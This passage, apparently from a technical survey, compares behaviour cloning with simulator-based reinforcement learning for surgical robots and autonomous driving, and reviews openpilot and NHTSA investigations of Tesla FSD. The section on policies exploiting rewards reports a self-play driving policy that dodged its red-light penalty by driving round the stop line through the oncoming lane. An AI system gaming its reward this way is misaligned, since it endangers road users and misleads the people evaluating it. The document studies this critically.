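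The training data consist of about 20 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, so 28% of the examples show how to correct an error. For the recoveries, the operator deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place, for example beside the tissue as after a missed grasp, and recorded only the way back, so the robot could not learn the mistake. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, gave the demonstrations. They used non-locking clips and did not fully close the scissors, so they could repeat each step many times on the same tissue.

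Nobody could collect such data from patients, because that would mean deliberately misplacing instruments thousands of times. Even on dead tissue, the team had to guess which mistakes the robot would make. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, described this in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) as probably the most complex part of the work. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), mentions a version of DAgger that refines the upper policy with corrections given in language.

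Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in training. It completed all 17 steps on each without human intervention, and ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The upper policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. Wrong corrections evidently did little harm, because the policy could issue another three seconds later.

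Eight successes in eight procedures show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot's failure rate is below about 31% per procedure. A robot that failed at 1% of steps would fail in about one procedure in six, yet it would still have a 25% chance of completing all eight.

The conditions were also much easier than an operation on a patient. All the tissue was ex vivo (outside a living body), so it did not move with breathing or bleed. The robot performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a damaged artery. People had already separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue. They had also excluded about a tenth of the gallbladders from the training data because the vessels crossed or branched abnormally. During the procedure, the robot paused while people loaded clips and changed tools.

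### From dead tissue to live animals

Other surgical tasks are harder to imitate. *SutureBot* (2025) says the tasks in SRT-H require notably less dexterity than stitching. In *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), GR00T-H, a general-purpose model for medical robots, averaged 64% success across the 29 steps of a stitching sequence on ex vivo tissue. Its success rate was only 20–30% on cutting steps, and it completed 25% of whole tasks on the SutureBot benchmark.

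In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot assistant for a narrower task, grasping the piece of bowel that a surgeon points to and holding it taut. It needed only 120 demonstrations and the endoscope's images, whereas SRT-H also used cameras mounted on the instruments, which often don't fit inside a patient. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial abdomen and in 80% of trials on ex vivo pig bowel. The team also ran it in live pigs but reports no success rate for those runs.

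The strongest result so far comes from a rabbit experiment in September 2026. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, without using a robot. A robot running a policy trained on these demonstrations then operated on four other rabbits and completed the removal in three. In the fourth, a limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

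The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to start each phase and could take control back at any moment. The team had planned for software to recognise the phases, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The policy was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds.

Yee and colleagues put their strictest checks on cutting tissue, which cannot be undone. The policy could switch on the electric cutting current only if its output passed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it. A separate rule stopped the robot if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the abdominal wall. Under the policy's control, no instrument strayed more than 0.84 millimetres.

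They also met two problems familiar from driving when choosing a policy. They withheld the position of the jaws from the policy because otherwise it learned to keep closing them whenever they were already closing. Retraining more of the image-processing network lowered the prediction error on recordings from 0.152 to 0.142 but raised the share of simulated runs with dangerous pressure at the entry point from 6% to 69%, so choosing the version with the lowest error would have meant choosing the most dangerous of those tested.

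### How long a human has to intervene

Krieger's team ran SRT-H slowly so that people could step in, and the robot took about 41% longer than a surgeon. A surgeon can also require the robot to pause before each cut. If the robot stops, its instruments can usually stay in place while the surgeon decides what to do.

Within a single movement, however, the surgeon has very little time to intervene. Yee and colleagues limited their instruments to 50 millimetres per second, at which a tip travels 5 millimetres in a tenth of a second. No one can react that fast, so safety depends on the surgeon approving each phase beforehand and on automatic limits during it. Krieger hopes that surgeons who are tired late in the day could watch the robot do part of the work and intervene if necessary, but this would rely on their attention when it is weakest.

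A driver cannot approve each manoeuvre in advance or pause the traffic. The car in the earlier lane-keeping example, one degree off course at 30 metres per second, would reach a barrier one metre away in two seconds. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs almost four seconds and 56 metres to stop, and it may end up stationary in a motorway lane. The robots in the study by Hoque and colleagues could wait until the person was free, but a car has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over. It therefore needs an automatic fallback, like the stored manoeuvre in Geiger and Straehle's safety layer, and sensors good enough to detect when to use it.

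## Practice in simulation: Waymo's BC-SAC, Gigapixel and DriveZero

The main reason for choosing behaviour cloning (BC) is that practice is dangerous, but a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and current simulators can run centuries of driving in a day. This raises the question of whether BC should still be the default. The three projects in this section rely progressively less on human trajectories, the recorded paths that BC normally copies, though all three still use some imitation.

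### BC-SAC adds a safety reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy at Waymo on human recordings and on practice in a simulator at the same time. Their method, BC-SAC, adds the BC objective to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

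The first term is the reward the policy collects while it drives in the simulator. The second is the log probability of the human's recorded actions, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but in other situations the guidance comes mainly from the reward.

The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road:

$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0)+\operatorname{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0)$$

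Here *d*_car is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and *d*_edge is the distance past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 0.5 metres inside the road edge receives a reward of −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. The formula does not reward progress, lane discipline or stopping at red lights, which Lu and colleagues expected the policy to learn from the human drivers.

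The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Lu and colleagues graded the scenes by difficulty with a classifier that predicted whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove the scene in simulation. The classifier was trained on about 86,000 examples labelled by people. The researchers then formed sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate collection of four million scenes.

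All the methods did best overall when trained on the hardest 10%. The table, based on results in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, gives the share of test scenes in which each of these policies hit something or left the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that practises in the simulator but receives no safety reward.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
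|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (RL alone) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

BC-SAC's advantage over BC was largest in the hardest scenes, where it had 55% fewer failures. On the general test set, it had 23% fewer failures than BC but did worse than MGAIL. Lu and colleagues' main result, a 38% improvement over imitation, is relative to MGAIL in the hardest 1% of scenes.

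Training on harder scenes helped BC almost as much as adding the reward did. A clone trained on all the data failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes, while one trained on only the hardest 10% failed in 5.79%. But when the training data was cut to the hardest 1%, BC's failure rate rose to 7.66%, while BC-SAC's was 3.61%. A reward can therefore partly make up for a shortage of demonstrations.

BC-SAC also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

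Some of the failures may be artefacts of replayed traffic. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had left the human's path. Seven others happened because the car moved into another lane, which MGAIL never did in a sample of 40 failures. The reward did not penalise moving into another lane, and imitation evidently did not fully prevent it.

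### Gigapixel: a teacher that practises and a student that copies it

BC-SAC received a list of vehicle positions and a map. A policy that drives from camera images is a much larger network, and photorealistic images are slow to produce, so billions of practice steps would be very expensive. Rowe and colleagues get round this with Gigapixel, a simulator from June 2026 that draws vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It can simulate 50,000 vehicle steps a second on one graphics processor. They train in three stages:

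1. A small teacher network learns by RL. It receives exact positions instead of images.
2. A larger student network learns to drive from Gigapixel's simple images by copying the teacher.
3. The part of the student that processes images learns to handle real camera images, while the part that plans stays fixed.

The teacher learns through self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles it meets. The traffic improves along with the policy, and near-collisions that are rare in recordings of human driving happen often. The teacher took 25 billion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 240 years of driving, in 24 hours on eight processors. Its reward has a dozen terms, including penalties for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. Each vehicle has its own random weights for these terms, so the traffic includes cautious and reckless drivers.

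In the second stage, the student gradually takes over the driving and eventually controls every vehicle. In each situation the student reaches, the simulator copies the scene and the teacher drives in the copy for four seconds. The student learns to predict the teacher's path. This is DAgger with a program as the expert, so labelling the student's mistakes involves no risk or fatigue. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL directly from images to reach a given driving score.

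The third stage uses pairs of images. For each real camera image, Gigapixel draws the same scene with boxes. A frozen copy of the student processes the drawing, and a second copy learns to produce the same result from the real image:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\pi^{\text{real}}(o^{\text{real}}),\,\pi^{\text{sim}}(o^{\text{sim}})\big)+\lambda\,\lVert E^{\text{real}}-E^{\text{sim}}\rVert^2\Big]$$

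The first term compares the two planned paths, and the second compares the internal features *E* that the planning part receives. Without the second term, the score in the HUGSIM simulator fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

### Cloned and practised planners compared

Rowe and colleagues compared their policies with behaviour clones that used the same network design, DrivoR, and learned from human paths. The regression planner outputs one path, while the scoring planner proposes 64 and chooses the one with the highest predicted score. HUGSIM's tiers differ in how aggressively the other vehicles behave.

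| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, BC | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Regression, Gigapixel | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| Scoring, BC | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Scoring, BC with added simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Scoring, Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Practice greatly improved the regression planner but gave the scoring planner only a small advantage, mostly in the medium tier. The clone trained with extra data from SimScale, a set of simulated scenes that include recoveries from unusual positions, came within half a point of Gigapixel. For a planner of this type, a team could apparently get most of the benefit of practice by giving BC better data.

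Another experiment separates the effect of practice from the effect of a better teacher. Rowe and colleagues trained the regression planner in Gigapixel with ordinary BC, then adapted it to real images in the same way. It scored 18.6, slightly below the clone of human drivers. The score was 30.1 when they used DAgger with the student driving only one vehicle, and 33.2 with self-play. So most of the gain came from letting the student make its own mistakes and learn to correct them, while self-play added about three points.

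The NAVSIM results fit this explanation. The clone outscored Gigapixel's planner, 80.9 to 77.8, when the test started from the human driver's position. From positions off the human's path, Gigapixel's planner led 63.5 to 59.4.

### Why the clone won in the hardest tier

In the extreme tier, both clones scored higher than their Gigapixel counterparts, the scoring clone by 11 points. Rowe and colleagues watched the recorded drives and concluded that this clone tends to drive fast, so it often gets past vehicles that are trying to hit it. Gigapixel's planner gives way to them and gets stuck. The clone's average speed at collision was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for Gigapixel. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the clone's average collision was roughly seven times as energetic.

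This is good evidence that the clone's collisions were more dangerous, but it does not prove that speed explains the higher score. The collision speeds are pooled across all four tiers and don't measure how often each planner crashed. Much of the difference in score is probably due to Gigapixel's planner getting stuck. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average of safety and comfort, and in the extreme tier the clone completed 47.1% of its routes and Gigapixel's planner 35.4%. If the clone had completed only 35.4%, its score would have fallen from 32.5 to about 24. That is still above the 21.6 that Gigapixel's planner scored, so Gigapixel's planner also seems to have done slightly worse on safety or comfort while driving. This calculation is rough because HUGSIM multiplies the two quantities for each drive before averaging.

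Capping the clone's speed and rerunning the extreme tier would test the explanation directly. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that the clone's lead doesn't make it the safer driver, but a car that stops and stays stopped when another driver is aggressive hasn't solved the problem either.

### DriveZero replaces the human demonstrator

DriveZero, which the carmaker Xiaomi published in September 2026, also has a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, starts from random behaviour and learns by RL in scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs. In half of the scenes the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the rest they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Some vehicles also brake suddenly in front of the car DriveRL controls, which rarely happens in the logs. Training ran almost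 200,000 simulated worlds at once and covered about 330 years of driving in about 21 hours on 96 processors.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

Colliding or leaving the road gives a penalty *h* and ends the run, which sets *d* to one. Reaching the goal gives a bonus *g* of 0.5. The six scores *q*, each between zero and one, cover lane keeping, distance from the kerb, comfort, speeding and similar qualities. Because the formula multiplies them, a policy cannot make up for a bad score with a good one. If two are 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the product is 0.25. A run lasts 110 steps, so perfect driving earns one point from this term.

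DriveZero's student network receives only real camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command. For each logged image, the teacher drives the scene for four seconds, and the student learns to reproduce the resulting path. The student never acts during training, so this is behaviour cloning, with an expert that learned by practising through RL.

Copying the teacher instead of a human did not by itself improve the student. In *DriveZero*'s NAVSIM comparison, a student that copied human paths scored 93.92 and one that copied the teacher scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 when the teacher also demonstrated other routes from the same starting point, such as a turn where the human had gone straight. A recording contains only the route the driver took. However, the differences are less than one point, and NAVSIM is not a closed-loop test.

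In closed loop on HUGSIM, DriveZero averaged 39.4, or 46.6 with SimScale's scenes added. The DrivoR clone scored 38.1 with the same added scenes. DriveZero also used a much larger image-processing network, so the teacher may account for only part of that gap. In the extreme tier, the two versions of DriveZero scored 28.7 and 27.6, both below the original clone's 32.5.

### What it means to outscore the human driver

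On nuPlan, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human's recorded drive in every test. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and the 0-to-100 score combines progress, safety, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules.

| Test scenes | Other vehicles | Replayed human drive | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | Replayed | 93.53 | 95.16 |
| Hard | Replayed | 85.96 | 89.97 |
| Random | Replayed | 94.03 | 94.50 |
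| Validation set | Reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Hard | Reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Random | Reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 |

The first three rows are a fairer comparison, and in them the teacher leads by between half a point and four points. The large gaps in the last three rows are not evidence of better driving, because the other vehicles in reactive traffic follow IDM and may end up somewhere new, while the replayed human car continues along its recorded path and cannot avoid them.

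Even that lead depends on what the score rewards. The teacher's reward covers many of the same qualities as the score, whereas the human drivers were just trying to reach their destinations. On NAVSIM, the student with added scenes scored 95.3 and the human 94.8. The human had perfect marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, while the student had 99.2 and 99.4. The student came out ahead because it scored 92.5 for progress and the human 87.5. In some scenes, the human hesitated or stayed stopped although the road looked clear.

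The teacher is also far from safe enough for public roads. With replayed traffic, its collision score on the validation set was 98.75 out of 100, so it must have lost marks for collisions in at least 1.25% of scenes. At that rate, a car would have a collision about every 20 minutes, although the test scenes may be harder than ordinary driving. Xiaomi has run DriveRL in a small fleet of real vehicles and has shown it driving on a crowded city road, but has given no figures for distance, interventions or collisions.

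### What "no human trajectories" leaves in

Gigapixel and DriveZero both claim to need no human trajectory supervision. This is accurate in that no network learns to reproduce a human's path, but both systems use recordings of human driving in other ways.

| System | Path the camera or driving policy copies | What else comes from recorded drives |
|---|---|---|
| BC-SAC | The human's | Scenes, all other road users |
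| Gigapixel | The teacher's | Starting positions, goals, commands, speed limits, pedestrians and cyclists, real camera images |
| DriveZero | The teacher's | Starting positions, goals during training, much of the traffic, real camera images |

Gigapixel still draws on some human judgement, because each vehicle's goal is where the recorded vehicle ended up and its speed limit is the highest speed the human reached plus a margin. A team would therefore still need driving logs, either from its own fleet of instrumented cars or from someone else, though the drivers would not have to drive well enough to imitate.

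*TerraTransfer* (2026) applies a stricter standard in self-play. It takes only the maps from nuPlan and generates starting positions, goals and traffic itself.

### Simple drawings and real streets

Gigapixel draws the world as boxes, which leaves out much of what a driver has to notice. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting among the things it cannot represent. *Pictura* (2026), a similar simulator, also omits the appearance of objects to gain speed. Adapting the image-processing part of the network to real photographs cannot fully solve this. If the simulator does not draw a ladder that has fallen on the road, the adapted network learns to produce the same features for a photograph of the ladder as for one of an empty road.

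The teacher also has information that the student lacks, as CARLA's scripted experts did. It receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles, including some that the student's cameras cannot show. DriveZero's student learns from real images instead of drawings, but it has the same problem with hidden vehicles and gets no practice at correcting its own errors.

Differences in physics can matter as much as differences in appearance. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies in a real car. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, until training randomly varied how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. A real car with worn tyres on a wet road could differ even more from the training simulator than CARLA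 does.

HUGSIM's reconstructed streets make it a better test than Gigapixel's own world, but its vehicles and their behaviour are still simulated.

### Policies that exploit the reward

An RL policy learns what its reward measures, and traffic rules are hard to write as formulas. Sisask and colleagues penalised their policy for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes ran the red light without a penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined in CARLA. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. A human driver would almost never swerve round a stop line, so a cloned policy would have no recordings from which to learn the manoeuvre.

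Neither DriveRL's reward nor the nuPlan score accounts for red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi added a penalty for running them. Violations in scenes where the human had obeyed the light fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so choosing between the two policies by score would have favoured the one that ran more red lights.

### Traffic made of copies

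Self-play produces traffic that responds to the car, but the other drivers are copies of the learner and may share its odd habits. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the vehicle on the main road gave way, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policies changed the outcome in only one case. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning the right-of-way rule, so a human who expected the car on the side road to wait could be in danger.

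The policy did worse with pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of cases where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, and it drove through in front of the pedestrian in 15% of cases where one was already walking across.

This makes distances between crashes in self-play hard to interpret. Sisask and colleagues cite more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, the system on which both they and Rowe's team modelled their work. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites figures for human drivers in the United States of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, and one per 24,800 by a count from San Francisco. But Gigaflow's cars drove among copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies self-play policies' difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads.

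### Thirty minutes of human driving

BC offers a cheap way to reduce that difference. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first cloned a small amount of human driving from Waymo's recordings. They then trained a new policy by self-play and penalised it for departing from the clone:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

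τ is the clone, and *D*_KL measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. BC-SAC compares the policy with the human in recorded situations, whereas this penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches by itself. The reward was simply +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Each policy took 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and then drove among replayed humans in 10,000 new scenes.

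| Human driving used | Collisions | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of recorded human driving to the training cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds. For comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, with some extra closed-loop training, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often as it had without human data, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The humans in the test were replayed from recordings and could not react to the car, so the test measures whether the policy fits in with what people did, not how people would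 respond to it.

Researchers disagree about how much human driving should influence a policy. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an imitation loss stops self-play from exploring freely beyond the recorded behaviour. That is a drawback if the policy could drive better than people, but a car that shares the road with people also has to be predictable to them. Rowe and colleagues left human paths out of Gigapixel to find out what self-play could do alone, and they expect the most capable real-world policies to use both self-play and human data.

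Cloning human paths is therefore no longer the obvious main method for a team that already has a fast simulator and a well-tested reward. A cloned policy is still the sensible starting point for a team without them, and the baseline for judging whether practice has helped. That baseline needs to be strong, because the scoring clone with added recoveries nearly matched Gigapixel.

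## Learned driving on public roads: openpilot, Tesla and Waymo

Learned driving software already covers very large distances on public roads, but it is hard to judge from road records how safe behaviour cloning (BC) is in practice, because makers disclose little about training. Of the three systems here, only openpilot has a published comparison between BC and other methods. Tesla and Waymo have described parts of their training, but not enough to show that either product is trained by BC alone.

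### openpilot: one policy trained in three ways

openpilot, an open-source system from the company comma.ai, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The software steers and controls the speed, but the person at the wheel must watch the road and remains responsible. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how comma.ai trained it. One network extracts features from the camera images, and a small second network uses the last two seconds of features to decide how sharply to turn and accelerate.

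They trained the second network in three ways. One was behaviour cloning on recorded human driving. In the other two, the network drove in a simulator built from recordings and learned from corrections.

The simpler simulator estimates how far away each point in a recorded image is, then redraws the scene from wherever the policy has steered. Pomerleau's software did much the same for ALVINN, and this simulator has similar faults. It has to fill in whatever the camera could not see, it gets reflections wrong at night, and nearby drivers do not react when the car swerves towards them. The faults grow with distance from the human's path, so the simulator typically stays within 4 metres of it. They also reveal how far the car has strayed, and the policy learned to rely on them, as ALVINN had with its smeared pixels. Goff and colleagues added noise that limited the features to roughly 700 bits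 of information, which leaves less room for these cues.

The other simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movements. It has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. When Goff and colleagues moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a somewhat smaller shift.

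Both simulators need a correct action for situations in which no human ever drove. A planning model supplies it. Besides the recent images, this model receives a piece of the recording from a few seconds later, so it knows where the human ended up and can plan a path back there. The policy then minimises

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\ell\big(\pi(h),\,\hat a(h,F)\big)\Big]$$

Here *h* is the recent history of a simulated drive, *F* is the recorded future, and *â* is the action that follows the planned path. In BC, *h* would come from the human's drive and *â* would be the human's action. The method resembles DAgger with a learned model in place of the expert. It still imitates people, since their recordings define where the car should end up and nobody writes a reward function.

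Goff and colleagues tested the three policies in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, starting the car slightly out of position.

| Test | BC | Practice in redrawn scenes | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error on held-back recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

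The clone predicted human driving most accurately but was the worst driver. The comparison is unusually clean because the policies had the same design and differed only in how their second part was trained. However, the tests covered only steering, and the baseline was plain behaviour cloning. A clone trained on disturbed driving, like the one Codevilla and colleagues built, would have been a stronger baseline.

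### What reached users' cars

comma.ai released both of the practised policies to users and collected data from a group of 500 over about two months. The policy from the redrawn scenes was switched on for 27.6% of driving time and 48.1% of the distance, over 47,047 trips. For the world-model policy, the figures were 29.9% and 52.5% over 40,026 trips. The comparison did not include the plain clone, so it offers no road evidence on how much practice improved on BC.

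These figures measure how often people chose to use the system, not how safe it was. A driver may keep using software that makes a dangerous mistake once a year. The difference between the time and distance figures implies that cars moved about two and a half times as fast with the system on as with it off, so people probably used it mostly on faster roads.

The learned policy also controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise control, which uses radar, set the speed and slowed for vehicles ahead.

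A later experiment suggests that such a component can prevent many collisions. Gao and colleagues adapted a newer openpilot model to create Lao Siji and tested both on 433 reconstructed scenes. The original model failed in 247, partly because it accepts no route and cannot turn at junctions. Further training on human recordings reduced this to 91, and training on corrected versions of the policy's own mistakes reduced it to about 35. But when they removed the rule that limits speed behind another vehicle, failures rose to 103, and front collisions that were the car's fault rose from about 15 to 76. A crash record for the whole car would not separate the effect of the training from that of the rule.

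### What Tesla has said about its training

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), from early 2024, described the software for city streets as a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips. This description does not establish that the network was trained by behaviour cloning (BC), because "end-to-end" refers to what the network covers rather than how it learned. Clips of human driving suit BC, but they can also be used to train a simulator or a network that recognises objects.

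FSD therefore probably learns in part by imitating human drivers, but how large a part can only be inferred. Tesla seems to use other kinds of training too. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, in a letter to the regulator published by Markey's office (2026), mention Tesla workers who label road markings and other details in videos from the cars.

Tesla also wrote in one post that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day, and concluded from this that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". The NoCrash experiments give reason to doubt that inference, because a policy can learn rare events badly even when its recordings contain them.

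### The low-visibility investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 that covered about 2.4 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and had six more incidents to examine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead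 or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA about limits in its data and labelling, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

The alleged defect is in the system that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver, a task much like that of the safety network in SafeDAgger. A fault in that system is weak evidence of how Tesla trained the driving policy.

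In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with some questions that would help to separate the two. The agency asked which software version each car was running, how many miles Tesla cars drive each month in each mode, and how many training examples for the visibility system show fog, glare or dust. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The letter is the latest public step in the investigation, which appears to be still open.

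### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into breaches of traffic law. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

The most common incidents were cars driving through red lights and cars entering oncoming lanes, for example during a turn or by crossing double yellow lines. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of trouble at red lights, and six reports from Tesla of crashes that followed, four of which injured people. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. NHTSA had another 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports about cars entering oncoming lanes. Investigators are examining whether drivers had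 enough warning and time to intervene.

Cars can run red lights for many reasons, so these incidents may not have the same cause as the red-light running by clones in CARLA. Several incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. That would fit a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of signals, at least as well as a general weakness of the training.

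NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. It then gave the company until 23 February to answer one of them (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still active in March, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, and appears to remain a preliminary evaluation.

### Fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged

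US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla withholds most of the content of its reports from the public as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, which sharply criticises this practice, compares the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, with local news. By 15 October 2026, it had matched Tesla's reports to nine fatal crashes that police or newspapers had described without mentioning driver assistance.

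One fatal crash happened in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August. Police reported that the driver of a Model Y lost control, crossed the grass between the carriageways and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same kind of records.

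The reports do not show whether a car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Electrek infers FSD in some cases from the manoeuvre, such as a turn at a junction. The inference is plausible, but a manoeuvre cannot show which software version the car was running or how Tesla trained it.

Two of the matched cars had stopped in a motorway lane before another vehicle hit them from behind. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* notes that Tesla had blacked out the description of events, the software version and the field for the system's operating area in both reports. Stopping for no visible reason resembles the inertia problem in CILRS, but a car could equally have stopped because its driver had fallen ill and no longer responded. The public reports do not contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

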